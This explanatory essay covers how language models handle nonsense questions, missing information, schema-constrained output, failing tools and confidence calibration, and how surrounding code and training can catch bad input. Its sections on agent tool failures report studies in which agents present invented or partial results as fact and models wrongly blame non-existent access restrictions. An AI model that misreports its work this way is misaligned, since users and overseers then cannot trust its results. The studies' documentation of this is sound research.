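The evidence supports Arena's explanation well for problems with missing information, but it comes mostly from small and medium-sized open models. The evidence is weaker for the invented concepts in BullshitBench, where reasoning helped some model families and hurt others.

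### Objecting to a good question

All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so the benchmark can't measure how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 objects to questions that do have answers. A program that replied "That question makes no sense" to everything would score 100 percent.

The studies of missing information do include answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues report that precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high. A system prompt that described when not to answer made models abstain more often without significantly reducing precision. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, most models rejected no more than about 1 percent of the complete school problems. Harder problems caused more false objections. Gemma 2 27B rejected 11.5 percent of the complete competition problems, compared with 38.5 percent of those with a missing premise. It may have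 wrongly judged problems unsolvable because it couldn't solve them itself.

But most of these answerable questions are ordinary. A more revealing test would use valid questions that sound like nonsense. For example, "Can one hear the shape of a drum?" is a well-known math problem, and "How do we pay down our technical debt?" is a sensible question from a software team, although it borrows its vocabulary from finance. None of these benchmarks directly measures how often models reject such questions. A benchmark could do this by pairing every nonsense question with a valid one that sounds equally odd.

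Training a model to object can make this error more likely. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn solvable maths problems into unanswerable ones, but a manual check of a sample found only 87 percent of the rewrites correct. Some of the others probably still had an answer, so the training would have rewarded "I don't know" on solvable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 50 percent of the problems from a 2023 competition when the rewrites made up 10 percent of its training data, compared with 57 percent when it was trained without them.

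Instructions to look for flaws can have a similar effect. *PremiseSQL* (2026) tested models that translate questions into database queries. When instructed more strongly to criticise the premise, the models filled gaps silently less often. More of their remaining errors came from reading too much into limited evidence, such as a few example database entries, when judging whether a question was faulty.

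## What goes wrong when a program relies on a model's reply?

A company that receives invoices from hundreds of suppliers will find the amount it owes under "Total", "Amount due", "Balance" and other labels. With ordinary code, a programmer writes a rule for each layout, and a rule can break when a supplier redesigns its invoice. A language model can read most of these layouts with a single instruction. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) lists extracting data from invoices, medical records and other documents among the most common uses of language models.

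The rules had one advantage. When an invoice fitted none of them, the program stopped with an error and somebody looked at the invoice. A model will usually return an amount anyway, so the code that called it gets no signal that anything was wrong.

### How silent failures add up

Suppose a program sorts 100,000 records a day into categories, and 1 percent of them are so badly damaged that nobody could recover the right category. A strict parser rejects these 1,000 records and raises 1,000 errors. Now suppose a model replaces the parser. It gives 95 percent of the damaged records a plausible category and replies to the rest with something the program can't use. The program reports 50 errors and accepts 950 wrong categories. (All these numbers are assumptions.)

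Errors have fallen by 95 percent, which will look like an improvement to anyone who watches only the error count. After 30 days, the database contains 28,500 wrong categories. These make up less than 1 percent of the accepted records, so spot checks may not find them quickly. Someone who checks 100 accepted records at random has a 38 percent chance of finding none.

The model may also correctly sort some records that the parser would have rejected. If half of the 1,000 were only misspelt and the model sorted those correctly, the silent failures would fall to 475, and 500 more records would have the right category. Whether the model is a better choice than the parser depends on how much more harm a wrong category does than a missing one.

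Errors also accumulate when a job needs several calls. If a job has 20 steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time, and failures are independent, all 20 succeed about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). For the whole job to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time. Real failures are often not independent. If one confusing record causes several steps to fail, the failures fall in fewer jobs, so more than 82 percent of jobs succeed.

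A chain of ordinary functions often stops at the step that fails. If a model fails silently at step 3 of a 20-step chain, the remaining 17 steps continue with the wrong value, and an engineer who notices a bad result at the end has 20 steps to check.

### The right form with the wrong value

Developers who need data from a model usually ask for structured output, a reply in a fixed machine-readable format. The most common format is JSON, which represents data as named fields, such as {"category": "toys"}. A schema lists the fields, their types and sometimes their permitted values.

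Many providers can enforce a schema with constrained decoding. Before drawing each token, the code sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the others. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide promises valid JSON with the required fields and the right types. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide promises that the model won't leave out a required field or make up a value outside the allowed list. It notes exceptions, such as when the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches the token limit before finishing the reply.

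These guarantees cover the form of the reply, and enforcing the form can hide a warning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the product sorter receives "asdkfj qweptz 88 // null" and the model has a 97 percent chance of replying that this doesn't look like a product name. "Electronics" has a 2 percent chance, and the other four categories share 1 percent. Constrained decoding rules out the 97 percent reply and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which raises "electronics" to 67 percent. The program receives a valid category and no sign that the model would most likely have flagged the input.

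Even with sensible input, valid JSON often contains wrong values. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each field of the reply with a verified answer. In averages that give complex schemas more weight, GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, scored 99.3 percent for valid JSON, 79.8 percent for correct values and 46.9 percent for entirely correct replies. The best model for each type of source got 83.0 percent of values right on ordinary text, 67.2 percent on text from scanned documents and 23.7 percent on meeting transcripts.

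The scoring was strict. A model got no credit for a field if it wrote "United States" instead of "American" or listed the right items in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9 percent. Singh and colleagues also work for a company whose own model is in the ranking, though it came sixth. Still, some errors were real and hard to spot. One reply described a musician as an "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist", an error no schema check could catch.

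Enforcing the format of a model's reply fixes only formatting errors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on tool calls, in which a model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it. Llama and Mistral models already produced well-formed calls, and enforcing the format changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement increased the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5.

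Enforcement can also make the content worse. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that accuracy could decline with complex schemas, possibly because a model that is free to break the format can skip a difficult field and still get the rest right. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points to another problem for small models, which may need to write out intermediate steps but have no suitable place for them in a rigid schema.

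### A form with no box for "unknown"

A schema that requires an answer leaves the model no valid way to say that there isn't one. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this with invented social media posts. Each post came with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in JSON that required a concrete value. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

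| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

When the schema required values, ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction every time. This result reflects the schema as much as the models, because any reply that followed the schema had to name a mood. Claude Haiku never invented a reaction, but it broke the format by explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields.

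The middle column is more worrying because the schema there allowed an honest answer. GPT-5.5 always gave one, but each of the nine open models invented a reaction at least 60 percent of the time. Prompt instructions didn't reliably help either. When Usman told six models not to infer the mood, four still inferred it every time the schema required a value, though this test had only ten trials per model.

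Usman also tested support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 named the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because the schema offered only a fixed list of moods, but it always wrote "no quote available" rather than invent a quotation. The three Claude models invented nothing, even though Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90 percent of trials. A model's results on one form may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle another. The inputs were all synthetic, and one independent researcher wrote them, so the study can't show how often models invent details in real products.

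In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested a subtler demand, a minimum number of items in a list. They asked eight open models to list items from 558 real documents, such as every request in an email. When the documents contained fewer items than the minimum, stating the minimum in the schema raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5 to 55.4 percent, even though nothing enforced the minimum.

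In one example, an email contained one request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence of background and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". All three entries appear in the email, so a program that checks each entry against the source would accept them. About half of the added entries in the study would pass this check. Barali and Paudel didn't test closed models, which may do better. In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 filled a list of this kind with invented content in only 3 of 20 trials.

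### Conversation in place of data

When a program expects JSON, a prose reply like Claude Haiku's is at least a visible failure, but the program can't easily tell a well-founded objection from a badly formatted answer. Claude Opus 4.8 also broke the format in 39 of 53 trials.

On the support tickets, Claude Opus returned valid JSON but chose its own fields, which gave a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The program would still have rejected the reply because the fields didn't match the schema, but a developer could write code to recognise such a reply.

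Conversational text inside a valid field is harder to detect. "No quote available" is an honest entry in a quotation field, and Usman rightly doesn't count it as an invention. But the field accepts any text, so a program that collects customer quotations will store those words as something a customer said, and any program that counts the quotations will count one too many. A person reading the list will understand what happened.

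### When an agent's tool fails

In an agent, the model also receives replies from other programs. It can call tools, which are ordinary functions such as a database query or a file reader, and it uses what they return to choose its next step. If a tool fails, the model has to detect the failure and then either try something else or report it.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, and set up one tool to fail in each of 2,100 runs. Each task had another way to reach the answer. They counted a run as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported the problem or gave no result. These are the results for five of the nine kinds of fault:

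| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data with no error | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Database locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. In 91 percent of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

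Agents fabricated results less often after repeated failures. Those that retried a visibly failing call three or more times did so in 7 percent of runs, compared with about 21 percent for those that retried once or not at all. An instruction never to invent values made fabrication rarer when the tool reported an error, but it didn't help with partial data, because an agent can't apply the instruction to a gap it hasn't detected.

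Better models didn't always fabricate less. DeepSeek-V4 recovered and answered correctly in 68 percent of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 63 percent, but DeepSeek fabricated in 5.5 percent and Haiku in 19 percent.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case, in which a model has to look up one value and the tool never supplies it. For example, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" with the status "ok". The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or blamed a restriction that didn't exist ("I am not able to access account balances").

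The rate of dishonest replies depended almost entirely on the status the tool returned. When the tool returned an error, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, gave no dishonest replies. When the tool returned "ok", the rate was 45.3 percent if a marker such as "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, 23.3 percent if the value was corrupted and 8.1 percent if the result was empty. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

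The two studies' results differ for explicit errors. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies after an error, while Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated in 15 percent of runs even when the system denied them access to a file. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent with a longer task can put together an answer from other files and earlier results, whereas a model that looks up one balance has nothing else to use.

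### Gaps in the developer's prompt

Even when the input is clean and every tool works, the developer's instructions may be incomplete. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* sorts prompt faults into six groups. The table gives one example from each.

| Group | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and intent | "Generate test cases", with no scope or format | Trivial tests that miss important cases |
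| Input and content | The prompt wrongly states that a function always returns a positive number | A consistent answer based on a false premise |
| Structure and formatting | The prompt opens a code block and never closes it | The model reads later instructions as code |
| Context and memory | A rule against changing the database drops out of a long conversation | The model changes the database |
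| Performance and efficiency | "Summarize the codebase", with no length limit | A very long reply that the next program cuts off |
| Maintenance and engineering | A developer fixes a prompt in one file but not its copy in another | Two parts of the product behave differently |

A model may also follow instructions in text that the program supplied as data. The taxonomy comes from a survey of research and company guidelines, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. In ordinary code, an unclosed bracket usually stops the program from running, but any of the prompt faults in the table may raise no error.

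Some faults come from a mismatch between the prompt and the code that reads the reply. If a prompt asks for a field called "defect" and the model writes "defects", a program that treats the field as optional may process the reply as if there were no defect. Enforcing the schema prevents this error, provided the schema and the program use the same name.

Models are convenient largely because they fill many of the gaps in a prompt sensibly. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do this, using 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, such as writing travel advice, and prompts that stated only ten at a time. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. They did best on formatting, such as starting with a summary, and worst on requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a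 warning about the weather.

But these defaults can change from one model version to the next. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama, compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim, and 14 percent less likely to mention customer support. A developer who relied on either behavior would have seen it become less common without changing the prompt.

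Models followed each requirement less reliably as the list grew, with a drop of up to 19 percent, so stating every requirement isn't a simple solution. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably follow long lists better, but a developer can still only state the requirements they have thought of.

### The same call with a different reply

A program can also get different replies from the same model with the same prompt. Suppose the product sorter gives a garden table a 70 percent chance of "garden" and a 30 percent chance of "kitchen". Two identical calls will return different categories 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the program crashes halfway through a job and starts again, it may file the same table in both categories.

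Faults are hard to reproduce because a developer who reruns a failed record may get the right answer and conclude that the problem has gone away. In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 invented a crowd's mood in 1 of 40 prose replies. If that is the true rate, a developer who made ten test calls would have a 78 percent chance of seeing no invented mood.

Always taking the most probable token removes the random draw, but a slightly different product description may still tip the balance towards "kitchen".

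The token probabilities would at least show that the choice was close, even though they can't reliably show whether a record made sense. Many developers can't see them, according to an essay that the technology publisher O'Reilly republished. OpenAI no longer provides them for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic never has, and Google provides them only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The essay argues that unreliability therefore depends partly on what companies choose to expose. That seems fair for close calls between two labels, but seeing the probabilities wouldn't correct a wrong answer to which the model gave a high probability.

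### Ordinary software fails silently too

Conventional programs also produce wrong results without an error. A ten-line script that adds up a sales table would have reported the same 32,000 as the agent if the file reader had given it half the rows and no warning. Many of the failures in the agent studies are modeled on this kind of fault. Six of the eight failure types that Sethi and colleagues tested involve a tool that returns "ok" without a usable value.

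The comparison holds best for data that is incomplete but plausible. Neither a script nor a model can be expected to notice missing rows unless something indicates how many there should be. A model may have a slight advantage, because it can recognise from context that a table looks too short. Kaynar and colleagues found some support for this when they removed the agents' written reasoning and fabrication after partial data rose from 38 to 52 percent.

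It holds less well when the fault is visible. A Python script that tries to convert "#Zx!!" to a number raises a `ValueError`. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest reply in nearly a quarter of such cases. A script that lacks permission to open a file also stops, unless a programmer has written code to ignore the error. The agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study got the same permission error from the operating system but still fabricated in 15 percent of runs.

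Conventional faults are also easier to fix once somebody finds them. The script will usually make the same mistake on the same file, so a programmer can trace it to a line, correct that line and add a test that fails if the mistake returns. A developer using a model has no such line to correct. They can change the prompt and see that the error has become rarer, but they may have to repeat the test when the provider releases a new version.

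## How can bad input be caught?

A developer can stop the string "asdkfj qweptz 88 // null" at any of several stages before it ends up in the electronics category. They can write code that rejects it before the model runs, give the model a way to report a problem, and write code that checks the reply. Whoever trains the model can also make it more likely to point out bad input.

### Before the model runs

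Code in front of the model can apply the same checks as any other program. It can reject a message that is empty, too long to be a product name, or so damaged that its bytes can't be decoded as text. If a task needs a contract, the code can check whether a file arrived instead of relying on the model to detect that it's missing. A test for at least one letter or digit would have rejected the three dashes that led Claude Opus 5 to write stories. These checks take almost no computing time and raise a real error.

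The best clue in the nonsense string is probably "null", which many programs write when a value is missing. A rule against "null" would catch this record and others from the same broken export, but it would also reject the occasional valid record that contains the word.

Checks on the words themselves are more likely to reject valid input. A dictionary test would reject "qweptz", but it would also reject "waht is teh captial of Austrlia" and many brand names. A language detector may misidentify a two-word product name because the text is so short. It is safer to flag a record that fails these tests than to reject it. The tests also miss incoherent questions such as the one about eating helicopters, which is correctly spelt English of a normal length.

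The developer's code can also check the prompt it assembles. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* recommends confirming that every code block and tag is closed, marking where the user's text begins and ends so that the model doesn't read it as instructions, and shortening a long conversation before it reaches the model's limit.

### In the request

If the product sorter's schema allows only five categories, any valid reply to nonsense will be wrong. The developer can add a sixth value, "cannot determine", and a separate field where the model describes any problem with the input. That field keeps remarks such as "no quote available" out of the data. The program can also count the reported problems and return the affected records to whoever supplied them.

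Spelling out exactly what the reply must contain helps. Li and colleagues gave three models the same 2,160 planning problems and varied the output requirements. The table shows how often a checking program accepted the whole reply, including the action or question in it.

| Model | Original prompt | Every field described | Evidence also requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.8% | 94.4% | 97.5% |
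| Claude 5 Sonnet | 32.2% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.8% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

The prompt caused many of the original failures. In the full set of problems, Astra correctly proposed a changed requirement all 720 times one was needed, but the checker rejected every reply because it lacked a field that the prompt hadn't clearly asked for. The models had to supply evidence such as the best choice under each possible preference. A product sorter could similarly ask the model to copy the words that determined the category, which would be difficult for an input like "asdkfj qweptz".

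Models given the option to abstain can also use it too often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models on factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75 percent. They abstained on 20 percent of the questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91 percent.

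The models declined to answer far too often. Moon's scores imply that they got about 47 percent of these questions right when they had to answer all of them. With the extra line, they answered 9 percent of the questions and got 84 percent of those right, which is less than 8 percent of the total. A developer who adds "cannot determine" should therefore count how often the model uses it on good records.

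### When is a question worth its cost?

The request can also state when the model should ask. "Ask if anything is unclear" is a poor rule because something is nearly always unclear. A better one compares costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 and a question costs 1, perhaps in minutes of somebody's time. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and assume for now that a question always leads to a right answer. The expected costs are:

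answer: (1 − p) × 10

ask: 1

Answering has the lower expected penalty if (1 − p) × 10 < 1, which means p > 0.9. More generally, if the penalty is W for a wrong answer and Q for asking a question, the model should answer when p is above 1 − Q/W. The penalties in this table are invented.

| Task | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of a question | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a film's actress in a chat | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
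| Filing a product | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Deleting files from a desktop | 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 |

In the earlier *Annie* example, the model's guess had a 54 percent chance of being right. That is just high enough for the chat, but far too low if the penalty for a mistake is 10.

The model can still be wrong after the user answers its question. If it would then be right with probability r, the expected penalty for asking is 1 + (1 − r) × 10, and the threshold for answering without asking falls to r − 0.1. If the user barely knows what they want, r might be only 0.8, and the model should answer whenever p is above 0.7. If only one fact is missing, r can be close to 1. When Li and colleagues had Astra continue after a reply to its question or proposed change, it completed 99 percent of 540 tasks.

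If the model can abstain instead of answering, penalties for wrong answers set the threshold in the same way, and a penalty of 9 again gives 0.9. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100. A penalty of 100 calls for 99 percent confidence, but the models hardly abstained more. Also instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

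Moon's models didn't follow the confidence threshold in the prompt either. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the abstention rate by less than one point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Moon reports that four frontier models tested in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent they still scored worse than a model that never answers. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90 percent sure" can't assume that the model will apply the rule.

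### Can a model supply the probability?

The program could apply the rule itself if it had a value for p. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model how confident it is. That number is usable only if the model is calibrated, meaning about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels.

Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

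A calibrated confidence score can still be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a calibration error of zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence in every answer, a program that rejects answers below 90 percent will reject them all. For a threshold to be useful, the model must also give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

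Some current models are fairly good at judging how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 percent confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. But five models did worse than the guesser would, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

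Calibration is much worse on harder questions. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and found calibration errors of 0.47 to 0.85, which means a model's stated confidence was typically off by at least 47 percentage points. Their conclusion that models can often report their uncertainty accurately seems too generous for this test.

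Small models' stated confidence may hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. The network may contain better information about its accuracy than its output shows. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the activations, but the direction that represents stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it.

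### Deciding outside the model

Ordinary code can apply the threshold to the model's confidence. When Wang and colleagues did this with stated confidence, all ten models lost fewer points at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below the zero it would have got by never answering. The code applied the threshold correctly, but the models' stated confidence was too high.

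Developers can correct the confidence if they have a set of answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, asked Qwen3-14B whether its own answer was correct and compared its scores for the tokens "True" and "False". They used 500 marked answers to fit a curve that converts the difference into a probability:

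p = σ(αz + β)

Here z is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", σ turns any number into a probability, and α and β are fitted parameters. This correction can lower excessive confidence, but it normally doesn't change the order of the answers. Terven and colleagues therefore also trained a second copy of the model as a selector, using 8,000 marked answers to teach it to recognise the right ones.

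The table shows averages over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85. The correction and the selector used only TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, was used to test whether they also worked on other questions.

| Source of the probability | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong when answered | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own score | 71.0% | 35.7% | 50.7% | 70.4% |
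| Corrected score | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions and made fewer mistakes. The corrected score was extremely cautious at the higher threshold, where it let through only two answers out of 2,000. On NQ-Open, all three methods did worse than returning no answers at all. (Automatic grading marked some right answers as wrong, but a partial check by hand did not overturn these results.)

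Moon found the same problem with new data. A threshold based on corrected scores worked well at 0.5 when the marked answers came from the test questions. But when they came from TriviaQA and the test used PopQA, which has many obscure facts, a threshold of 0.75 gave worse results than never answering. A developer should therefore mark a few hundred replies from the actual product. In one of Moon's experiments, 100 marked answers were too few to beat never answering at that threshold, but 200 were enough.

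These methods use token probabilities, which many commercial providers hide. The selector's method needs only the text of the question and answer, so it could in principle work on a closed model's replies, but Terven and colleagues tested it only on answers from the model they had copied.

### Checking the reply

For some tasks, code can compare the reply with the source. An amount the model extracts from an invoice should appear in the invoice, and the line items should add up to the total. These checks catch invented values but can miss a real value in the wrong place, such as a subtotal in the "total" field.

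The parser should also tolerate harmless differences in format. When Li and colleagues required bare JSON, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrapped it in code-block marks in 501 of 540 first replies, and the parser rejected all 501. A parser can easily remove these marks without guessing what the model meant.

Another check is to run the same request more than once. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models each answer 4,326 factual questions twice, then judge whether the two answers were consistent and abstain if they weren't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but also reduced right ones.

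The earlier garden table shows why. If the sorter chooses "garden" 70 percent of the time and "kitchen" 30 percent, two independent replies agree 58 percent of the time, and 84 percent of those agreements are on "garden". Three replies all agree only 37 percent of the time, but 93 percent of those agreements are on "garden". Requiring all three to agree cuts the error rate among decided records from 30 to 7 percent, but the program makes three calls per record and leaves nearly two-thirds of such records undecided.

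Comparing repeated replies can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model nearly always classifies a certain kind of gibberish as electronics, three replies will probably agree on that wrong category. The check is also pointless if the code always picks the most probable token, since the replies will then normally be identical.

A limit on length and cost stops the runaway replies that random characters sometimes cause. The code should treat a reply that reaches the limit as a failure, even if the text looks usable. Agents also need a limit on the number of calls.

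The remaining records can go to a person, who may be able to look up the original record or phone the supplier. If 5 percent of 100,000 daily records need a person and each takes two minutes, that is about 167 hours of work a day. The cost rule can reduce this work by limiting human review to records where a mistake would be expensive.

### Testing with damaged records

A developer can measure how well these methods work by taking records with known answers and damaging them in controlled ways. The following invented results describe a test of the product sorter with 200 records in five versions. "Question" means the model reported a problem with the input, and "rejection" means ordinary code stopped the record.

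| Version | Right category | Question | Rejection | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 189 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| One typo | 185 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Key word removed | 30 | 118 | 4 | 48 |
| Random characters | 0 | 21 | 161 | 18 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The sorter repairs typos well, and the code catches every empty record. The weak point is the third row, where "garden table" might have become "table". The model named a category for 78 of these records and was right on 30 (38 percent). Using the earlier costs, the 48 wrong categories cost 480, while asking about all 78 records would have cost 78.

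The first row shows that the checks stopped 8 of 200 good records, or 4 percent. If 99,000 of the day's 100,000 records are good, the checks would produce nearly 4,000 needless questions and rejections. Even if the other 1,000 all consisted of random characters, only about 90 would fail silently. A test that used only damaged records would not reveal the needless questions and rejections.

Damaging records in pairs is a useful refinement suggested by Li and colleagues' planning problems. The developer removes "garden" from "white garden table" in one copy of a record and "white" in the other. The first change may call for a question, but the second shouldn't. A sorter that responds to every missing word with a question would get only the first one right.

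Small tests can mislead, because a check that lets through none of 200 damaged records could still have a true failure rate of about 1.5 percent. The developer should run each record several times, since the replies vary, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes. Damaged records from the product's own logs are better than simulated ones, because simulated typos can be too mild.

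### Rewarding abstention and questions

Training can make a model abstain more, but how many right answers it loses as a result varies a lot. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised factual errors. Before this training, the model rarely abstained, and 22.3 percent of its answers to PopQA questions were right. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions and got 40.2 percent of the rest right. Out of every 100 questions, right answers fell from about 22 to 18 and wrong ones from about 78 to 27, which is an improvement for most purposes.

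*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had a less favourable result on medical multiple-choice questions. It gave Qwen-3-4B a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know". Wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent, but the model said "I don't know" to 41 percent of the questions, leaving 48.7 percent right, compared with at most 67.5 percent before. A smaller Granite model given the same reward abstained on every question.

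*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this by adjusting the reward during training. Abstaining earns a larger reward on questions the model seldom gets right. The reward for abstaining also drops if the model abstains too often across a batch of questions, and rises if it abstains too rarely.

A model trained with a fixed reward learns a fixed level of caution, but mistakes do more harm in some products than in others. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent requested.

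An earlier attempt failed largely because of one step in the training algorithm, according to He and colleagues. The algorithm samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose half the replies are right and half are wrong. With a target of 50 percent, right replies get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the training signals are +1 and −1. With a target of 90 percent, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the signals are again +1 and −1 and the larger penalty has no effect.

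He and colleagues leave out the division, which makes the signals +5 and −5 for the higher target. Very high targets could then dominate training, so the researchers shrink the rewards for those targets as training continues.

Their explanation may also help explain why reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains in Terven and colleagues' work. Terven and colleagues also left out the division, but they scored a right answer as 1 minus the threshold and a wrong answer as minus the threshold. These scores always differ by 1, so the threshold again has no effect on the training signal unless at least one of the sampled replies abstains.

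Abstention learned through training can be fragile. Moon trained an OLMo model on examples of when to answer at different thresholds, and at a threshold of 75 percent it answered only 1 percent of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to over 93 percent. Anyone who relies on trained abstention should test it with the exact prompt their product uses.

Training can also make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reduced a model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 while its accuracy stayed at about 35 percent. The model made about as many mistakes as before but stated low confidence for most of them, so a program could catch those mistakes with a confidence threshold.

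Training should reward a question or an explanation only if it is useful. *Abstain-R1* gives its model credit for explaining what is missing only if the explanation matches the real gap. Its 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and remained strong on answerable ones. Other models have lost more ability for similar gains, such as the Qwen model that learned to say "I don't know" but dropped five points on school maths.

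### What belongs in code and what needs training

The code around the model should catch any fault that a fixed rule can detect, such as empty messages, missing files, broken formats, totals that don't add up and replies that never end. Training a model to notice these faults would be wasteful, and the model would still be less reliable than a few lines of Python.

Code can't detect that a well-formed question has a meaningless premise, or that a maths problem lacks a number, unless somebody has anticipated that exact fault. Otherwise, the model has to detect the fault and mention it in its answer. Better prompts can help, but reasoning models often raise the right doubt and then answer anyway, and removing that habit probably requires training.

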